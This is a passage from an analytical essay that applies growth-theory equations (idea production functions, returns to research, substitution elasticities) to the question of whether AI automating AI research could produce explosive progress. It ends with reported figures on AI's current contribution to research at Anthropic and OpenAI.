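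Part of the answer is that growth can look steady even when r is only close to 1. After two centuries, an economy that began by growing 2% a year would be growing by 2.08% if r were 1.01 and by 1.92% if r were 0.99. If r were 1.1, growth would have risen to 3.3%, which economists would probably notice. So r doesn't have to be exactly 1, but we still need to explain why it would fall within such a narrow range.

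Economists have long found the requirement awkward. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) notes that most theories of endogenous growth need spillovers between innovators to have one precise strength, which detailed observations do not confirm. Robert Solow's 1950s model, still standard in textbooks, avoids the problem by leaving technology and labour outside the loop. Both grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain, and the rest of the economy ends up growing steadily too. Because the model assumes steady growth in technology and labour, it is not evidence that loops tend to produce steady growth.

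Perhaps growth has not been exponential in the first place. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The amount itself increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern across countries and periods, and report that professional forecasts fit it too. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who developed semi-endogenous growth theory.)

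If productivity (A) starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% in 50 years. Growth in income per worker slows less, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to use more machines. With the bakery's production formula, income per worker eventually rises with A to the power of 1.5, so its yearly gains keep getting larger even when A's do not. If productivity has grown this way, the direct feedback from productivity to further productivity has been weaker than Hanson's premise implies, and the "steady" growth rate has been slowly falling between jumps.

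### An outside input that keeps growing

A more common explanation is that the loops are too weak to sustain growth by themselves, and that some other input keeps rising and makes up the difference. Suppose that the two factors have exponents of 0.5 on their own levels and cross effects of 0.4, and that each also depends on the number of workers, with an exponent of 0.1. If the number of workers grows by 1% a year, steady growth at rate g requires

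0.5g = 0.4g + 0.1 × 1%, so g = 1%

Without the cross effects, g would be only 0.2%. The loop multiplies the effect of the growing workforce by five, but the workforce determines whether growth continues. Steady growth does not require an exact equality between the cross effects. With cross effects of 0.3, growth is still steady, at 0.5% a year. The semi-endogenous version of the idea production function works the same way, with researchers as the outside input.

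Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measure research productivity by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the amount of research behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about as long as it did in the early 1970s, but requires more than 18 times as many researchers. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. They estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years.

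National figures alone could be misleading. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, each product still gets the same amount of research, and ideas about any one product may be no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at particular products, including corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Crop yields kept rising at fairly steady rates, while research aimed at improving them grew much faster.

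Research gets harder much faster in some fields than in others. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling about 22 times while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more research than the one before. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, so research effort must rise almost ninefold each time technology doubles to keep growth constant. This is partly because overall technology doubles far more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip.

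The measurements cannot fully distinguish between ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. The β estimate of 3.1 assumes no duplication (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, the same figures imply a β of about 1.55. In either case, adding researchers has offset a strong tendency for progress to slow.

But this explanation leaves open why the outside input should grow exponentially. Jones's answer is that twice as many people can have twice as many children. Yet US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, according to Roodman, while income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820. Research effort kept rising because the country moved a larger share of its people into research, and that share has a limit. With β at 3.1, growth of 4.3% a year in research effort supports productivity growth of about 1.4%. If research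 effort grew only as fast as the population, at 0.7%, it would eventually support productivity growth of about 0.2%. On this account, the last century's steady growth was partly the result of a long transition that cannot continue indefinitely.

### More ideas than anyone can develop

Martin Weitzman offered a different explanation in 1998. Weitzman, in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. They form 4,950 pairs, and 1% of the pairs turn out to be useful, which brings the total to 149. Those ideas form 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61. Continuing the process gives:

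| Round | Ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | |
| 1 | 149 | 49% |
| 2 | 210 | 41% |
| 3 | 319 | 52% |
| 4 | 607 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,939 | 219% |
| 6 | 18,889 | 874% |

Growth looks roughly exponential for three rounds, then becomes far faster than any exponential. Weitzman argued that people's ability to process so many possible ideas then limits growth.

Suppose every idea in use earns $1 million a year, firms spend 6% of this on new ideas, and each new idea costs $2 million to develop. An economy with 100 ideas can develop 3 more in a year, and one with 1,000 can develop 30. Growth is 3% in both cases, however many promising combinations are available.

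This explains well why a combinatorial explosion of possibilities need not cause an economic explosion. It explains less well why growth is exactly exponential. In the example, growth stays at 3% only because the cost of developing an idea, relative to what it earns, stays constant. If that cost rises as ideas accumulate, growth slows, and if it falls, growth accelerates. The model therefore still requires an exact equality, but in a different place. Bloom and colleagues' results also suggest that costs have risen, at least when one measures progress in percentages.

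In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who tried to build an AI on the principle of combining ideas would soon discover how little that principle explains. His main objection is that history fits any theory in which ideas outnumber developers. This objection is sound, because while developers are scarce, a world with a thousand undeveloped good ideas will grow as fast as a world with a trillion.

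Growth might not explode even if developers became plentiful. Somebody would still have to examine the combinations, and the sixth round of the example produces about 1.7 million new pairs. The explosion also depends on 1% of those pairs being useful, and if that share fell fast enough as ideas accumulated, there would be no explosion. Weitzman's model therefore supports Hanson's premise only while the capacity to develop ideas depends on the size of the economy, and it gives little guidance on what would happen otherwise.

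### A sequence of exponentials

Hanson based his premise partly on a statistical study of world output over two million years, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He fitted several curves to 54 estimates of output, most of them derived from population estimates. The first curve was a sum of four exponentials. The second blended three exponentials and allowed some transitions to be more gradual than others.

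| Period | Doubling time, sum of four | Doubling time, blend of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

A sum of exponentials can grow at an increasing rate even though each part grows at a constant rate. If an old sector makes up 99% of the economy and grows by 1% a year, while a new one makes up 1% and grows by 10%, the whole economy grows by about 1.1% a year at first, 4.8% after 50 years and 9.8% after 100, as the new sector comes to dominate. This happens even if neither sector helps the other, so a rising growth rate does not prove that there is an explosive feedback loop.

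Hanson also noted that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the whole, as computer hardware was. Such parts almost always slow down when the size of the total economy begins to limit them, and they rarely change the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. This describes the second premise better than the idea that loops cancel out, because a fast loop is usually limited by something it needs and cannot produce.

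The two curves missed the data by an average of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's curves has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, which makes it easier for his curves to fit closely. The estimates for early periods could also be wrong by far more than 10%. Hanson also tested how well the curves forecast growth, with mixed results. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The blend, which he preferred, predicted a 22-fold rise.

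Hanson extends this pattern by one more jump to forecast that output might one day double within weeks. Roodman points out that a continuing series of such jumps would itself lead to a singularity, because each period would be much shorter than the last. Growth can therefore be steady between jumps and still be explosive over the whole series.

### A noisy hyperbola

Roodman fit a single rule to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, but random events also push output up or down, and their effects carry forward into later growth. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, which makes r about 1.55. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by about 46%.

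Starting from output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, and almost none avoids an explosion. This result is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient data. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest figures by about 2.7, and changed later ones by less, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. He took the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, rather than as a literal forecast, and thought the system might collapse as well as take off.

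The model fits badly in two periods. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1960, growth has increasingly fallen short of what the model predicts. If the model were right, its errors should be scattered at random, not clustered in one direction. The run of high values suggests that industrialization was a break with the past, as Hanson thought, and the later run of low values is evidence against continued acceleration.

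### How much the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that there is very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which he considered better grounded, were weak evidence against a steady rise in the growth rate. He concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

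The early acceleration in Kremer's population figures depends on his estimate for AD 1. His figures imply that population grew about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.061% a year from then to 1500. If the population in AD 1 was one and a half times his estimate, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows instead of speeding up. Durand's estimate for AD 1 was even higher than that.

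In the discussion of the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that these figures were too noisy to use, but did not think this favoured separate jumps. A model with three exponentials has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth rose over centuries after 1500, so the model fits the data from that period badly, even though they are the most reliable. He found a jump easiest to believe at the start of farming, when people began to grow more food than they found.

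Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. He replied that Garfinkel had focused on whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, which would make r equal to 2. Growth still reaches infinity if r is 1.5, so evidence against Kremer's curve is not evidence against acceleration in general. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Roodman, in turn, thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in separate episodes and that these might all be over.

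The data rule out a constant growth rate over the last 12,000 years, since growth today is many times faster than it could have been on average before 1500. Since about 1960, growth has also not kept accelerating as a hyperbola would require. But the data are not good enough to tell reliably whether growth before 1500 rose in a few jumps or accelerated continuously with noise. There are also too few jumps on record to estimate with much confidence how likely another one is.

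### Which inputs output can buy

The regularity in Hanson's second premise is narrower than it sounds. The steadiest long series is income per person in leading economies, which covers 150 to 200 years. US population growth slowed over that period, so growth in total output slowed too. If income per person had grown at its average rate throughout, total US growth would have fallen from about 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s.

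The two-factor condition suggests why growth has not exploded. Let X be technology, let Y be all the inputs that an economy acquires more of as it gets richer, and let s be the exponent on those inputs, so that output is XY^s. Roodman recalculated Bloom and colleagues' national estimate with research measured in money. On his figures, once technology has doubled, the same research budget adds only an eighth as much to it. If fixed shares of output go to research and to the other inputs, then, leaving out constants,

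dX/dt = X^(−3) × XY^s = X^(−2)Y^s

dY/dt = XY^s

Growth explodes if s > 3(1 − s), that is, if s is above three quarters. If output can buy more machines and buildings but not more people, s is about one third, and growth slows unless the population rises for some other reason. In Roodman's simulated economy, output also supports more people and educates them, so s is 0.9 and growth explodes even though ideas are getting harder to find just as fast.

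The threshold of three quarters depends heavily on an uncertain measurement. Roodman's simulations used a much milder assumption, that the same research budget adds about 70% as much once technology has doubled. This lowers the threshold to one third, which would put an economy that can add only machines right at the threshold. His fit to the last 12,000 years suggests that ideas have not become harder to find at all over the long run, in which case almost any value of s would be enough.

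Even so, a limit on human labour is the most convincing explanation of why growth has been steady. It fits both the long acceleration, when more food meant more people, and the slower growth after rising incomes stopped increasing births. It also does not require the cross effects to have one exact value. Hanson's premise is therefore a reasonable expectation wherever a loop depends on something its own output cannot supply, but not a general law about feedback loops. Human researchers have been such a limit so far, and bottlenecks such as slow experiments might be one if machines took over the researchers' work.

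## Growth equations applied to AI that does AI research

For most of history, higher output supported more people, and therefore more inventors. Rising incomes broke that link, but AI could restore it in another form. If AI systems could do AI research, better software would let the same computers do more research. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it now describe this loop with the same equations from growth theory and disagree mainly about the numbers to put in them.

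### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sorted opinions about self-improving AI by the multiplication factor k that each implies. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. The usual argument for a low k is that each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose an AI's improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work then yield 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the yield to only 3.0013, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

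If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, with each system contributing only a little. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, an AI gains so much from rewriting its software or acquiring more computers that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky did not think that one historical curve could settle the matter, because different inputs had different returns. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. But better programs had reached a rating of about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power that IBM's Deep Blue had used to reach 2,700. He wanted a single causal model that would explain all such cases.

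He found support for this in economics. Robert Lucas had pointed out in 1976 that a regularity in past data can vanish when people change their behaviour. For example, while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, low unemployment came with higher inflation. When the bank stopped restraining inflation in order to push unemployment lower, firms and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern shifted. Lucas proposed modelling the behaviour behind the regularity.

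Yudkowsky thought that Moore's law was a regularity of this kind. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed the trend continuing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replied in the paper that the pace should depend on how fast the engineers think, as he had argued with his example of uploaded chip engineers. He also set out the obvious objection that the difficulty of improving transistors, unlike their number, can't be measured directly.

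The idea production function partly satisfies both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It makes progress depend on researchers and existing knowledge instead of the passage of time, as Yudkowsky wanted. Economists have also spent decades comparing it with data, as Hanson wanted.

### Research labour as computing power times efficiency

In that function, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), L is the number of researchers. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

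L = C × A

Substituting this into the function gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is less than β.

Suppose λ is 0.6, so that twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, r is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes about 1.6 times as many researchers. The doubling supplies twice as many, so growth speeds up. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8, and keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2.5 times as many researchers, which is more than the doubling supplies, so growth slows. The table shows how many months efficiency takes to reach each level if the first doubling takes six.

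| Software efficiency | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 32 times | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 1,024 times | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| About a million times | 43 | 120 | 605 |
| Infinite | 46 | never | never |

Steadily adding computing power can sustain growth even when β is 0.8. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as computing power, which in this case is three times as fast. If developers added 10% more computing power a year, efficiency would eventually rise by about 30% a year. An expanding human workforce has supported the same kind of steady growth in the wider economy.

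The equation describes AI that becomes cheaper to run, and therefore more plentiful, but no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. This seems right only if the AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some problems need better researchers, more copies will not solve them, and the equation overestimates what efficiency can achieve.

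Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Hanson, guessing that adding more minds would help less than making them larger or faster, and that improving their design would help most.

### Estimating λ and β

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out which side of the threshold AI is on in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, those doublings take three months and then four and a half, so progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress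 slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

They therefore looked for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They call this number r, but it differs from the returns exponent. In the idea production function it equals λ/β, so the threshold is again 1. The table gives their figures. All but the last come from the research group Epoch AI.

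| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

By comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply returns to research of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and more than 5 for transistors on a chip. An AI improving itself with the economy's average returns would soon slow down, while one with the returns of chip making would improve faster and faster, so the outcome depends on which kind of research AI research resembles.

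Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields. Epoch's estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 and measures research by the number of people in the field. The estimate also concerns the efficiency of training an AI, whereas L = C × A requires the efficiency of running one. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and improvements made after training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. These adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to change the answer.

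Even a process that fizzles out could be fast at first. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. If the ratio is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden went on to estimate how far such a process might go. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. But they acknowledged that both studies draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of research returns, so the second is not independent support for the first.

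Tadepalli used more recent data and got a ratio of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better measurements of this rate would resolve more of the uncertainty than all the other measurements combined.

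The ratio of λ to β does not determine how soon growth becomes infinite. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same ratio as 0.3 and 0.2, but if the first doubling takes six months, output reaches infinity after 46 months with the first pair and 90 with the second. A low λ also means that a sudden increase in AI researchers achieves less, a possibility raised in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A millionfold increase would speed up research about 4,000-fold if λ is 0.6, but only 63-fold if it is 0.3. Developers could partly avoid this problem by using efficiency gains to make each AI think faster instead of running more copies, since one fast researcher does not duplicate anyone's work.

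*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors that help one another. It also adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. As with the two factors in the previous section, growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Software might therefore pass the threshold with help from other sectors even if it could not do so alone.

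### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With dA/dt = kA^r, any growth that is faster than exponential must reach infinity at some date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this follows from the choice of equation. Ord's alternative, with the constant k added, is

dA/dt = kA log A

Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A. The rate keeps rising, but more slowly than any positive power of A would. If A starts at 2 and doubles in the first year, it squares every year, reaching 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, about 4.3 billion. A eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date.

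The difference is how quickly the doubling times shrink. In this equation, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Similarly, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, progress would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number rises, because they learn from one another. But Ord calls this a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily prevent it. This growth would hardly matter if it could arise only from exactly this equation, but it becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

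### The time each round takes

In a differential equation, an improvement starts to help at once. In practice, an AI has to find a better design, test it and often train a new system before the new system can contribute. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. The continuous version, with r = 2, reaches infinity in finite time. In rounds, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If a round takes six months, A grows more than a millionfold in two and a half years, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date.

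The opposite case needs hardly any improvement per round. If A rises by just 1 each time, but the rounds take six months, three months, one and a half and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into a year and A becomes infinite at the end of it. Ord therefore gives two conditions for infinite growth:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount.

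AI capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the improvements are large enough and the rounds shorten fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds shorten towards zero, but their total time is still unlimited. Capability then remains finite at every date, however large the finite improvement in each round.

Fermi's reactor shows how much generation time can matter even when k is the same. About 0.6% of its neutrons were released late, and the reaction could not grow without them. According to Yudkowsky, a reactor with the same k that did not depend on late neutrons would have doubled its output every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. He had this difference in mind when he imagined an AI that could improve itself without waiting for new chip factories.

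Some ways of improving AI take much longer than others. Ord puts the time at seconds for changes to an AI's scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), months for a better way of training, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. An AI could redesign its scaffold many times a day, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. The faster improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the slower ones are likely to eventually limit how fast AI improves.

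Eth and Davidson had already answered this objection by arguing that training could get shorter too. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can use a factor of ten to train a better system and a factor of three to finish sooner, which would cut a two-month run to 20 days. If developers could repeat this indefinitely, the time would approach zero. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They also think that a fast race would encourage shorter runs, because a system that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

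Both arguments can be right over different ranges. Cutting the generation time from two months to 20 days looks possible, but cutting it from 20 days to a second may not be. Growth would accelerate until the generation time reached its minimum, then become exponential at a higher rate, as with the uploaded engineers whose chips take at least a month to make. It would level off as AI approached a physical or practical limit. Ord considers this sequence plausible, and it looks much like the jumps between steady growth rates that Hanson found in economic history.

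The disagreement about whether growth can reach infinity is mostly about the lowest possible generation time, and it matters less for safety than it might seem. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, because people would have only a year to adjust to each decade's worth of progress.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The equation L = C × A assumes that AI can do all the research. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens if AI can do only some of it. They modelled production, including the production of ideas, as a set of tasks that depend on one another. When machines do most tasks cheaply, the remaining tasks limit total output, much as process development limited how much Intel gained from faster chip design. In 2026, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti analysed these "weak links" and expected any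 acceleration of economic growth to be slow because of them.

How much the weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is between 0 and 1, adding more of just one input raises output a little, but only up to a limit. Tadepalli applied this model to AI research and used a σ of 0.61 between tasks. The table shows how much more research a fixed number of people could do if AI did its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity.

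| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, σ = 0 | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

The limits rise so steeply partly because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the whole human workforce can concentrate on the remaining tenth. But for any given share of tasks that AI can do, research cannot exceed the limit, however efficient AI becomes.

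A sustained explosion in this model therefore requires two things to improve fast enough. One is efficiency, for which the condition is essentially λ > β, as before. The other is capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If μ is the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks when the level of AI technology rises by 1%, the second condition is

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Improvements in efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, research is still limited by the tasks that humans have to do. Greater capability lets AI take over more of those tasks, but without better efficiency, the same computing power has to cover more and more work.

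Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of task that AI can complete with 50% probability, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Combining this with how long different tasks take people gave a ratio of 3.45 for the second condition, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The threshold is again 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

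This is a good answer to the claim that a single human task must stop an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates the last task, but growth can still become infinite because the human share keeps shrinking. But this depends on μ staying constant. If AI mastered 99% of the tasks and made no headway on the rest, the limit in the table would stop rising and progress would eventually slow. The measurements may also miss the hardest tasks. Ord points out that METR's figure could become infinite for an AI that did routine computer work perfectly but lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

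### Whether computing power limits research

AIs that do research also need computing power for experiments. If a million AIs have good ideas but can test only a hundred at a time, most of the ideas won't be tested right away. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an intelligence explosion can occur only if computing power and cognitive labour substitute for each other easily enough in AI research.

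The crucial number is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between thinking and experiments. The next table shows how research output changes as the amount of thinking rises while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. It assumes that the two start out equally important.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
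| A million times as much | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double research output. Output can grow without limit as thinking increases if σ is 2. Small increases in thinking have similar effects in all three columns, so experience with a modest number of AI assistants may not be enough to tell which column is right.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If A rises a hundredfold and each experiment needs a hundredth as much computing power, thinking and experiments both increase a hundredfold on the same hardware, and neither limits the other. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an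 experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

They also give the best counterargument. Past researchers kept getting larger computers, and may have found so many improvements because each new scale had methods nobody had looked for yet. With fixed hardware there would be no new scales to explore, and ideas could get harder to find much faster than they have so far. In the equation, β would then be higher than past data suggest. Reducing the computing power each experiment needs would not help much either if useful experiments always had to be about as large as the best current systems. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for training and experiments, so its 49% does not account for this objection.

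A shortage of computing power would matter less if AI could also produce more of it. The economists Philip Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough by itself. This agrees with the earlier result that growth depends on which inputs can be bought with output. If output can be spent on chips that do the work of people, the supply of labour no longer depends on births.

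Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds would generally take longer to get going. New software can spread to existing computers within hours, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

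## How far AI now speeds up the making of better AI

Yudkowsky tested the strength of Intel's feedback loop by imagining its engineers working with different computers. We can apply the same test to AI developers in late 2026 by asking how much more slowly they would improve their systems if they had to use AI from a year or two earlier. Nobody has run this experiment on a whole company. The best available measurements suggest that progress at one leading developer would slow by something like 40%, though the true figure could be much lower. Other published numbers seem to imply a far larger effect, mostly because they measure something else.

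### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Reports about AI's effect on AI research give the share of tasks that AI performs, the speed-up of a particular task, or the speed-up of overall progress. The first two can be very large even when the speed-up of overall progress is small.

Suppose a team takes 100 days to find and test an improvement to an AI system. It spends 30 days writing code, 30 deciding what to try and checking results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. AI then takes over 90% of the coding and does it ten times as fast. People still spend 3 days on code, and AI does the other 27 days' worth in 2.7 days. The project now takes 75.7 days, so the team works about 1.32 times as fast. If writing code took no time at all, the project would still take 70 days, and the team would work about 1.43 times as fast.

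Developers make AI better by training it on more computing power as well as by improving the software. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at ten times the speed, and this makes software progress 1.32 times as fast. If software accounts for 60% of overall progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress becomes 0.6 × 1.32 + 0.4 = 1.19 times as fast.

This calculation somewhat understates the speedup because it assumes that the team does the same project as before. When code takes almost no time to write, a team writes more of it and tries ideas it would once have skipped. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, supposed that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that each hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. The total amount of code could then at most double. Real increases have been far larger, so researchers must be using code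 differently, and they probably get less from each additional line.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of its three measurements is the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

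The 26% is a share of work, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the AI-led work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since AI-led work still takes time and needs checking. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is probably more informative than the 26% itself.

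Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered in October. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) adds that each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In June, when the increase was eightfold, Anthropic itself warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, according to the website Tokenfeed. In a survey of 130 employees, the average estimate was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. An October 2025 post at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of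 code that is worth very little.

Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' work for each workday of human labour. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, this would mean about four times as much research labour as human researchers alone provide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

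### From more code to more finished work

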